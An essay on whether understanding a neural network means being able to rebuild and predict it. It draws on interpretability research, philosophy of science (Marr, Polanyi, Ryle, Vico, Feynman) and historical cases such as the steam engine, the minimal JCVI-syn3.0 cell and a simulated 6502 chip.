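# Does understanding a neural network require being able to reproduce and predict it?

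## The question, and the facts about neural networks it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. People choose the operations, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in them. Neural networks recognise faces and play Go, and those called large language models write prose and software.

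Anyone who has those numbers can copy the network exactly and run the copy on any input to see what comes out. Yet many of the people who build neural networks say they do not understand them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every company at the frontier of the field had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing.

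The puzzle predates current models. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow this code in an ordinary course. After training, researchers also have every weight and elementary operation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how the network's processing works.

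One view, familiar from engineering and physics, is that fully understanding a thing means being able to make it and predict what it will do. Whether that view is right, and whether anyone can meet that standard for a large network, depends a good deal on what "make" and "predict" mean.

### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is a *unit*, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and a further number called the bias (which counts as a weight from here on), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max{x, 0}, which turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. A *layer* is a row of units that all take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If h is the list of numbers leaving one layer, the next layer computes ReLU(Wh + b), where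 W is the matrix, or table, of its weights and b is the list of its biases. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, describes every network as a big stack of matrices, which is about right.

Training usually starts from random weights. The programmer supplies examples and a *loss*, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, the loss and this learning rule make up the *training recipe*.

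A large language model is a very big neural network whose basic objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Further training, for instance on sample conversations, turns this text predictor into a chatbot.

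Anyone with the weights and code of such a network can inspect every number and operation in it, and can stop the computation at any point to read all the intermediate values. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But the weights come with no description of what each number does.

### Knowing, reproducing and predicting

People can know a system in at least three ways, for which philosophers use various terms. *Operating knowledge* is knowing how to use a system and get results from it. *Knowledge of principles* is knowing the general rules by which a kind of system works or is made. *Knowledge of parts* is knowing what each part of a particular system does and how the parts together produce its behaviour. Most drivers have only operating knowledge of their cars, which is enough for driving. Amodei says people understand economies, snowflakes and the development of the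 human brain "at the level of principles but not in detail", and he puts AI systems in the same group. Some scholars hold that whoever designed a network already understands it. Researchers who say they don't understand the networks they design mostly mean that they lack knowledge of the parts.

"Reproducing" a network can mean three different things. *Copying* duplicates the file of weights. *Re-running the recipe* trains a new network in the same way. Training usually starts from new random numbers, so the new weights will differ from the old ones even where the skills are very similar. *Rebuilding from an explanation* means making a working system from an account of how the original works, without copying it or training a new one. Lillicrap and Kording had this last kind in mind when they imagined an "intermediate language" in which people could write an image recogniser or a Go player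 directly.

"Predicting" similarly has two senses. *Prediction by running* means executing the system or an exact copy to find out what it will do. *Prediction from an explanation* means working out what the system will do from an account of it, without running it.

Anyone with a network's file can easily copy it and predict the network's outputs by running the copy. A clerk who had never heard of gradient descent could run the copy on a million inputs and forecast the original's output correctly each time, given the same random draws. The clerk would not thereby understand the network, just as someone who photocopies a Sanskrit manuscript does not thereby learn to read it. So these abilities cannot be the standard in dispute. Running a copy also covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

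It is harder to say how much understanding is shown by re-running a network's training recipe. This takes real expertise in making networks of a certain kind, but it can leave the trained network as opaque as before. The two tests that start from an explanation are the demanding ones.

### Marr's levels, in a chess program

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. A chess program written by hand shows how they differ.

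The computational level describes the task, which is to choose a move that helps to win from a given position. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the program uses to do this. The program might try every line of play three moves deep, score each resulting position by adding up the pieces (3 points for a knight, 5 for a rook) and pick the move with the best outcome. Or it might look the position up in a table of old games. The implementation level is the code itself and the chip that runs it.

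Suppose an opponent knows that a program plays chess and also has a printout of every instruction in it. The opponent has a complete description of the program at the top and bottom levels, but doesn't yet know where it is weak. An opponent who has worked out that the program searches only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes effect on the fourth.

The designers of a neural network choose its objective and can read every weight, but training determines the level in between, which is the method the network uses. A network trained on chess games might memorise positions, search ahead, or do something chess players have no name for, and its designers don't specify which. Most of the disagreement about whether people understand networks is about how much they know of this middle level and how much it matters.

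### A network with two units

All of these distinctions fit inside a network small enough to hold in the head:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network has one input, two units and an output that adds the units' values. The input weights are 1 and −1, the output weights are both 1, and the three biases are 0, which makes seven parameters. The network computes the absolute value of its input.

Its operator has typed in 3 and got 3, typed in −2 and got 2, and uses it to remove minus signs.

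The network's trainer knows that it has two ReLU units and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error, using examples such as (−2, 2) and (3, 3). If, partway through training, the second unit's input weight, v, is −0.5 and the other six numbers are already right, the network returns 0 + 1 = 1 for the input −2, but the correct output is 2. Near this point the output equals −2v, so the loss is (−2v − 2)², and its slope at v = −0.5 is 4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves v from −0.5 to −0.9, and the output rises to 1.8. A few more steps bring v very close to −1. The trainer can check all of this arithmetic without considering what the second unit is for.

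A sensible training recipe doesn't guarantee the result either. In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this same target function, using ten layers of two units each, which is more than enough capacity to represent it exactly. In over 90 percent of 1,000 runs, the network died, meaning that it returned the same constant for every input. A unit that outputs 0 on all the training examples has a slope of zero, so gradient descent doesn't change it, and when this happens to a whole layer, no information about the input gets through. Lu, Shin and colleagues also proved that, with the usual random starting weights, the probability that a network is dead before training begins approaches 1 as layers are added at a fixed width. Widening a ten-layer network to ten units per layer brings that probability below 1 percent. Knowing such principles is useful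 to anyone designing a network, but they give only the odds over many runs, so the trainer still has to look at a particular run to learn what it produced.

Someone who knows the parts can say that one unit passes positive numbers and outputs 0 for negative ones, that the other flips the sign of its input and then does the same, and that the output adds the two. It follows that deleting the second unit would make the output 0 for every negative input and not change it for positive ones. It also follows that f(x) = f(−x) for every x, which no number of test runs could establish.

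We can find f(−7) by running the network by hand, which gives ReLU(−7) + ReLU(7) = 0 + 7 = 7. We can also predict it from the explanation "return the magnitude". The magnitude of −7 is 7, so we don't need to compute either unit. This saves very little work here, but the saving would matter if the formula had billions of terms.

The phrase "return the magnitude" is also enough to rebuild the network's input-output behavior. A programmer who has never seen the network can use it to write "if x is negative, return −x; otherwise return x", and the program will match the network on every input without copied weights or training. But the program works differently from the network, as does 2·ReLU(x) − x, another formula that always gives the same answers. The phrase explains the network only at Marr's computational level. To rebuild the network's own method, the programmer would need the algorithmic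 account, in which one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how closely an explanation matches what a network computes, in both its outputs and its internal steps. The phrase matches the outputs exactly but doesn't describe the steps.

### When there are billions of weights

Anyone who has a large language model's weights can inspect it as fully as the two-unit network, but it performs too many computations for a person to understand it by reading them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and that developers do not understand how their models do most of what they do.

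A programmer could write a function from the instruction "return the magnitude", but could not write a language model from the equally short "predict the next token". Lillicrap and Kording suspected that no short instruction would be enough. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose one, while centuries of instructional books on Go have not produced anything comparable. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, image-recognition networks had resisted compression below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. They attributed this to the network storing mostly particular facts about the world, which no principle generates. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones.

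The argument is strong against a compact account of everything a large network does, but much weaker against accounts of single abilities. Gyges cites research on one such ability, addition. Language models appear to represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or helix and to add by rotating. When a model is asked how it got the sum, its output describes carrying digits, as taught in schools. Nobody designed the rotation method, and researchers found it only by looking inside the models.

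It is also less obvious what the parts of a larger network are. Each unit in the two-unit network has one job. In a well-known image network, researchers found a unit that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and cases like it persuaded much of the field that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the insides of networks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that soon followed from Goodfire, found that neurons can be described concisely and predicted.

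Other researchers were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings is understood by anyone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, a network's size still makes it harder to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to predict almost as well. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Combining the units in the two-unit network took one addition,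 whereas a reader with a correct label for every one of these neurons would still have to work out how they combine to produce a single token.

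## Operating a system, knowing its principles, and knowing its parts

Labeling every neuron would give us a parts list, which doesn't explain how a machine works. Engineers and philosophers encountered this gap between knowing a machine's parts and knowing how it works long before neural networks existed, in machines that anyone could take apart.

### Riding a bicycle

Most people who own a bicycle can ride it, but fewer know much else about it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, cite the psychologist Rebecca Lawson's finding that most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame or identify where they go.

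Hardly any cyclists know what keeps them upright either. Michael Polanyi explained it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). When a cyclist starts to tip to the right, he turns the handlebars to the right, which sends the bicycle into a curve, and centrifugal force pushes him back up. For a given lean, a slower bicycle needs a tighter curve. The radius that balances the lean is r = v²/(g tan θ), where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At a lean of 5 degrees, a cyclist needs a radius of about 19 metres at 4 metres per second and about 75 metres at 8 metres per second. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorizing it would not enable a beginner to ride.

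The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its usual names, *knowing how* and *knowing that*. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the idea that a skill consists of knowing facts. One of his arguments is a regress. If acting intelligently always required considering some fact first, then considering that fact intelligently would require considering another one before it, and nobody could ever begin. He also argued that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one, and that people acquire skills gradually, through training, but can be told facts more or less at once.

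The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews replies from philosophers who think that skills consist of factual knowledge. Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without stopping to think about it. If people can act on a fact without considering it, the regress never starts. The point about the stupid player is harder to answer. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "You could swim that way too," and the pupil can believe this and still be unable to swim. The usual reply is that the pupil has to grasp this fact in a special, practical way. Carlotta Pavese models this kind of grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system running it can already perform. But this makes ability part of the definition of the knowledge, so both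 sides agree that verbal instruction alone can't teach someone to swim.

Ryle thought that understanding was part of knowing how, since a spectator has to be able to play some chess to follow a game. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability, and counts handling a thing successfully as one way to show it. A good cyclist knows what would happen if she braked hard on wet leaves, so she surely understands how the bicycle responds in the conditions she is used to. Ylikoski adds that this isn't enough in science, where people have to be able to state what they know. Someone who has learned by long practice how to phrase requests to a chatbot is in about the same position as the cyclist.

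### Operational principles

Polanyi also argued that to know how a machine works, one has to know its *operational principle*, the way its characteristic parts combine to achieve its purpose. In a pendulum clock, for example, a falling weight drives the wheels and hands, and each swing of the pendulum lets the wheels advance by one tooth.

Polanyi argued that physics and chemistry alone cannot explain a thing as a machine, because they do not state what it is for. Physicists could record the position and composition of every piece of metal in a clock and predict where each piece will be in an hour. The record would leave out nothing about what the clock will do, but it would contain nothing about telling the time. Physics can also explain why a clock loses ten minutes a day, but that is a fault only because of what clocks are for. Polanyi's argument is close to the thought behind Marr's computational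 level.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, adopted Polanyi's term "operational principle" in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). The operational principle of the aeroplane goes back to George Cayley, who in 1809 proposed using rigid wings for lift and a separate source of power to push the machine forward. Inventors before him had mostly copied birds, whose wings do both jobs. After Cayley, designers knew what kind of machine they were trying to build, but not how thick its wings should be or what shape to give the propeller.

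Vincenti's book is largely about how engineers fill that kind of gap, often without a theory. From 1916 to 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford because no theory of the time predicted a propeller's performance well enough to design by. They varied the shape step by step and plotted the results, and designers could use the charts to choose a good propeller without knowing why it was good.

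This sort of knowledge becomes unreliable outside the test conditions. In the late 1930s the Consolidated Aircraft company tested a wing shape by an independent inventor, David Davis, whose reasoning its engineers could not follow. The shape did so well in the wind tunnel that Consolidated used it on the B-24 bomber. Vincenti concluded that it had probably kept the air flowing unusually smoothly over the polished model, and that the rougher wings of real aircraft would have lost most of the benefit.

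People who design neural networks also rely heavily on trial and error. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, an article from before chatbots were common, describes engineers running 1,000 different networks to see which one works.

### The steam engine before thermodynamics

In the same article, the mathematician Boris Hanin compares neural networks to steam engines before anyone had a theory of them. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen knew this operational principle, and natural philosophers had known since the 1640s that air has weight, but nobody yet knew how heat turns into work.

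Engineers improved the engine for more than a century anyway. James Watt patented a version in 1769 that needed much less coal for the same work. John Smeaton tested one variation of Newcomen's design after another, and by 1772 he had nearly doubled the work it did per bushel of coal. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824, 112 years after the engine near Dudley, and hardly any engineers read it. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put thermodynamics into something like its modern form in 1850 and 1851, when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had already been carrying passengers for twenty years.

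The theory revealed a limit that a century of building engines had not taught anyone. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 30°C (303 K), the limit is 19 percent for steam at 100°C (373 K) and 33 percent for steam at 180°C (453 K). Newcomen's engines converted less than 1 percent. An engineer who knows the formula knows that hotter steam makes better engines possible, and that no design can exceed the limit, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

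Hanin thought that neural networks had perhaps reached the stage of the train, and that a theory might do for them what thermodynamics did for engines. Even if it did, we would not necessarily know their parts. Carnot's limit holds for every heat engine, so it doesn't show where a particular one leaks, and someone has to open that engine to find out why it wastes coal.

### What an explanation by parts contains

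Watt did this in the winter of 1763–64, while repairing Glasgow University's small model of a Newcomen engine, which ran out of steam after a few strokes. He knew the operational principle but couldn't tell from it what was wrong. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold. The cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge condensed on the metal before the cylinder could fill. The cylinder had to be hot to fill with steam and cold to condense it. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Engines built this way burned less than half as much coal for the same work.

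Philosophers of science would call Watt's diagnosis a mechanistic explanation. It identifies a system's components, the activity each one performs, and how they are organised to produce the system's behaviour. The organisation is easy to overlook. If the valves of a Newcomen engine open in the wrong order, the engine raises no water, even though it has the same parts performing the same activities.

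In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how scientists arrive at such explanations. Scientists break the system's behaviour down into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuild the system using what they found (recomposition). Watt, for example, split the stroke into filling and condensing, traced both to the cylinder, and built an engine that separated them.

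Kästner and Crook want researchers to study trained neural networks in this way, much as biologists study organisms. They describe CLIP, an image model that would mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

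People don't all acquire the three grades of knowledge in the same order. Watt understood the parts of the Glasgow model sixty years before Carnot's theory, and many physicists who could derive Carnot's limit could not drive a locomotive.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

An explanation by parts can be correct and still be too long for anybody to use. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test of usability in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005). They called a theory intelligible to a group of scientists if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. In their account, understanding a phenomenon requires an intelligible theory of it that also meets the ordinary standards of logic and evidence.

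Their example is the theory that a gas consists of molecules flying about. Suppose someone heats a gas in a sealed box. The molecules speed up and strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A physicist can see this at once, and can work out the size of the increase with little calculation. If every molecule doubles its speed, the molecules hit the walls twice as often and twice as hard, so the pressure quadruples.

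A computer could instead track every molecule in the box. Its operator could enter any starting conditions and read off the pressure, probably more exactly than the physicist could estimate it. But an operator who knows no physics, asked beforehand whether heating the box will raise or lower the pressure, can rely only on earlier runs. De Regt and Dieks require a person to know the direction of the effect and roughly why it occurs, for a whole class of cases, before anyone has computed one. The operator can predict the pressure by running the simulation without knowing any of this.

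Whether a theory passes this test depends on the skills of the people using it. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson draws on de Regt to argue that neural networks are becoming more intelligible as researchers develop better tools and concepts. Thompson interprets Lillicrap and Kording's demand for a compact account as a demand for a theory that people can use, and distinguishes this from a true explanation of how a network works. The true explanation may be complicated, and a preference for simple ones could lead researchers away from it.

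A theory can also be intelligible and false. Carnot thought of heat as a weightless fluid that drives an engine by falling from hot to cold, as water drives a mill. No such fluid exists, but it is easy to see what follows from the picture, and Carnot used it to conclude correctly that the limit on an engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

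People can also be wrong about whether they have an explanation at all, as the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated in 2002. They taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. During this process, they re-rated how much they had known at the start.

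The first ratings were at about the middle of the scale, according to the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, interviewed in Cook's *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell after people tried to explain the devices. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, report an effect size of d = 0.49 for two of the studies, or about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average first rating is higher than about 69 percent of the later ones.

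Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller drop for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films. They found no drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. So people seem to judge their operating knowledge fairly accurately but to overrate their knowledge of parts.

When people are asked how well they understand a zip, they might think of how well they can use it rather than how it works. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this on 83 students by telling some of them from the start to rate their grasp of the physical workings. With that instruction, ratings no longer dropped after students tried to explain a hand-operated air pump, and they dropped less for a zip. Zemla and Corral got a similar result without asking for explanations. They showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked how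 well they understood how each one works. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw the devices whole and 4.22 among those who saw them with their parts exposed. The type of picture affected the ratings for every device except the spray bottle.

Confusion over the question doesn't fully explain why people's ratings of their own understanding fall. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. In the second and third, the researchers told everybody in advance that understanding meant being able to describe each step and how it causes the next, and ratings still fell after an attempt to explain. Ratings also fell for things people hadn't tried to explain. For example, people who had tried to explain a zip also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Part of the drop must therefore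 be a general loss of confidence, so we can't use its size to measure exactly how much people had overrated their knowledge of zips.

Ylikoski suspects that scientists are prone to the same illusion. Participants in these experiments could compare their explanations with an expert's, but scientists working on an open problem cannot. Journals also give authors detailed rules for presenting data and methods, but none for presenting explanations. He offers this as a hypothesis, since Keil's experiments were on ordinary people, but it is plausible. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overestimate their understanding because they credit themselves with knowledge they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

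### Understanding in degrees

Ylikoski thinks understanding comes in degrees, even though a sudden insight can make it feel all-or-nothing. For him, understanding a thing means knowing what depends on what in it, and so being able to say what would happen if something were different. People understand more or less depending on how many of these what-if questions they can answer. Some people know a computer's hardware, others know one of its programs, and most just use it, but each of them understands something about it. Thompson likewise holds that a system is a "black box" only relative to a question. For someone who only wants to know which function a neural network computes, the weights are a complete answer.

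An obvious objection is that this makes it far too easy to claim that we understand a system, because there is always some question about it that a person can answer. A company could truthfully say that it understands its language model, and mean that it knows how to train one. The experiments on zips suggest that the company might not notice that its customers meant something else.

Ylikoski's partial reply is that one can always ask *what* somebody has understood. A claim to understand something then means little until the question is specified, and the standard can be as strict as that question. It is better if the person making the claim doesn't choose the question. Rozenblit and Keil's participants, for example, had to answer a question about the mechanism that somebody else had set.

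The word "full" is still a problem, because full understanding would presumably mean being able to answer every question about what would happen if some part or condition were different, and people can't do that even for simple machines. Physicists have had equations for the motion of a bicycle since 1899, but many of them thought a bicycle could stay up without a rider because of the gyroscopic effect of its spinning wheels, or because the front wheel trails behind the steering axis like a castor. In 2011 Jodi Kooijman and colleagues showed that neither effect is necessary by building a bicycle that had neither and still balanced by itself after a push.

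## Whether reproducing a system shows that one understands it

Kooijman's team settled an old argument about bicycles by building a bicycle. People often trust an explanation more once somebody has used it to make something, and some have held that we understand only what we can make.

### Vico's principle

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable (*verum et factum convertuntur*). He thought that knowing a thing means knowing how its elements fit together, and that only its maker can know this. He concluded that only God fully knows nature, because God made it. People can be certain of geometry, in his view, because they made up points and lines, and the rest of geometry follows from their definitions. Vico used the principle against Descartes, who had built his philosophy on the certainty that he was thinking. Vico replied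 that people are aware that they think, but they did not make their own minds, so they can't know from this awareness how a mind works.

Giambattista Vico conceded that people come closest to knowing nature when their experiments produce something like it. In *New Science*, first published in 1725, he argued that people can also understand laws, customs and states, because people made them.

But people don't make states the way they make geometry. A geometer chooses every definition and can check each step that follows. Nobody chose the elements of Roman society this way, and Vico himself thought that institutions grow out of what people do for narrower purposes. So a population can make something without any member knowing how its elements fit together. Training a neural network is more like this than like geometry, because the trainer chooses the training procedure but doesn't choose the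 weights it produces.

### Feynman's blackboard

When the physicist Richard Feynman died in February 1988, his blackboard at Caltech had the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" written on it. It also had the advice "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved." The Caltech Archives keep a photograph of the board, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988).

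Taken literally, the first sentence means that if Feynman understands something, he can create it. It doesn't imply that anyone who can create a thing understands it. Vico's principle includes both claims, and people often quote Feynman as if he had meant both too.

Feynman probably wasn't thinking of building things, either. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, a post by the biologist Christina Agapakis, notes that synthetic biologists are fond of the line, but that Feynman was a theorist, whose field is better known for creating equations than physical things. The advice about solved problems also suggests this. Anyone can look up the answer to a solved problem, so knowing how to solve it must mean being able to work it out alone. According to James Gleick's biography *Genius*, Feynman prepared for an examination as a graduate student by filling a notebook with the parts of physics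 he didn't know, taking each one apart and working it out again for himself.

The cyclist's formula, r = v²/(g tan θ), shows what this kind of creating adds. A student can memorise it and get every answer right. To derive it, the student has to notice that gravity tips a leaning bicycle over with a torque of mgh sin θ, where m is the mass of bicycle and rider and h is the distance from the tyres to their centre of mass. The turn pushes the bicycle back up with a torque of m(v²/r)h cos θ. Setting the two torques equal cancels m and h and gives the formula. A student who has done this knows why a heavy rider needs no wider curve than a light one. If a wind blows from the side, the same student can add a third torque and derive a new formula, which a student who only memorised the old one could not do.

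### Stars, beer and pigeons

Astronomers can explain why the Sun shines, although nobody can make a star (one like the Sun would take about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of gas). The Sun's gravity squeezes and heats the core until hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium, which weighs about 0.7 percent less than the hydrogen did, and the missing mass leaves as energy. Astronomers can calculate from the Sun's brightness and E = mc² that it loses about 4 million tonnes every second in this way.

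The explanation also predicts how many neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, should reach the Earth. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis looked for them with a tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine and detected only about a third of the expected number. Some physicists suspected that the theory of the Sun was wrong. In 2001 and 2002, measurements from a Canadian detector that could register every type of neutrino showed that most of the Sun's neutrinos change type on the way to the Earth, and that the total was about what the theory predicted.

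So understanding something doesn't require making it. The only reason astronomers can't make a star is that they lack the materials. In Feynman's sense they regularly create stars, because they can start from equations for gravity, pressure, heat and fusion and compute what a ball of gas of a given mass will do.

Being able to make something isn't sufficient for understanding it either. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what fermentation was. The Bavarian beer law of 1516 allowed barley, hops and water and did not mention yeast. Brewers knew that some foam or sediment from one batch would start the next, but not that it was alive. In the nineteenth century Louis Pasteur showed that living yeast turns the sugar into alcohol and that other microbes turn beer sour, which explained why good recipes sometimes failed. Breeders could likewise produce a new variety almost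 to order, and Darwin learned a great deal from them, but in 1859 he still wrote that "the laws governing inheritance are quite unknown".

Brewers and breeders were very good at repeating a procedure. Parents also repeat a procedure when they produce a child's brain, and nobody takes this as evidence that they understand brains.

### A cell with 473 genes

Unlike brewers, who had no theory of what they were making, biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute had plenty of theory when they set out to make the simplest possible living cell.

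In 2010 the institute assembled the whole genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, from laboratory chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, where it took over. The researchers also encoded quotations in the DNA. According to The Scientist, one was Feynman's line, misquoted as "What I cannot build, I cannot understand", and Caltech sent them a photograph of the blackboard to correct it. Their genome was almost an exact copy of the natural one, so by itself it was evidence of skill in chemistry but not of knowing what the genes do.

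The next project, which Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues described in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), was harder. They wanted a cell simple enough for biologists to work out what every gene was for. They started from the copied genome's 901 genes and used existing knowledge of molecular biology and some early experiments to decide which ones a cell could do without. They built the reduced genome in eight segments and tested each one with the other seven-eighths of the original. Only one segment gave living cells, and those grew poorly. The team concluded that they did not know enough to design a working genome from first principles.

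The researchers then turned to trial and error. A transposon is a piece of DNA that inserts itself at random places and usually disables the gene it lands in, so the genes disrupted in surviving bacteria are ones a cell can lose. They collected about 30,000 different insertions and grew the survivors for more than 40 generations to weed out the slow-growing ones. They classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as dispensable. A cell missing any one of the remaining 229 survived but grew less well, and the first design had left out many of these genes.

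A second design kept them. This time every segment worked on its own, but all eight together did not produce a living cell. The main reason was redundancy. Two genes in different segments could do the same essential job, so each seemed unnecessary when tested separately, and the design had removed both. After two more rounds of putting genes back and taking others out, the team had JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. Its genome is smaller than that of any known natural organism that can grow and divide by itself. The new cell doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for the cell they started from.

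They could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes. For 84 of these they had a rough idea. They might know, for instance, that a gene makes a transporter but not what it transports. They had no idea what the other 65 did.

Biologists have since reduced these numbers, though by less than it may seem. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, looked for functions as an engineer would, by asking what jobs a cell needs done. Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, counted 91 genes of unclear function among the 493 in syn3A, a sturdier relative of syn3.0. The latest count for syn3.0 comes from Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They began with 56 genes that still had no informative label after Danchin and Fang's work and found resemblances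 to known proteins for 16, which leaves 40. They left out genes with a rough label, so their 56 should be compared with the 65 genes whose function was completely unknown in 2016, not with the 149.

These 16 are computer predictions that biologists still have to test, and some raise new questions. One gene resembles the gene for a bacterial toxin, but all four building blocks that the toxin needs to function have changed. Yet the cell dies without this gene, and nobody knows why.

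Researchers built syn3.0 without learning what a third of its genes were for, but they learned a lot from the designs that failed. The first one tested the accumulated knowledge of molecular biology and revealed a gap that had not been obvious from the literature. The 2010 genome could not have revealed this gap, because a copied gene works whether or not anyone knows what it does.

### An exact copy of a computer chip

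Nobody had a complete account of how the bacterium works against which to check an explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version was used in an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the circuits under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, were connected. A simulation based on this wiring tracks every transistor and runs the original games.

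Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so it covered only the start-up. They then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But 186 transistors were each necessary for just one game. Transistors do elementary jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and each of these 186 did a job that only one game happened to need. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the same results that some transistors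 are specific to Donkey Kong.

Someone who knows how the chip adds can say much more about this kind of damage. An adder works in binary, column by column, and carries when both digits in a column are 1. If a fault loses the carry from the lowest column, every sum of two odd numbers is 2 too small, and all other sums are still right.

The other methods did little better. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, though the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. Transistors were hardly correlated in pairs but were correlated in large groups, as neurons are. Average activity in different regions of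 the chip rose and fell in rhythms like the brain's, but these were only by-products of the computation.

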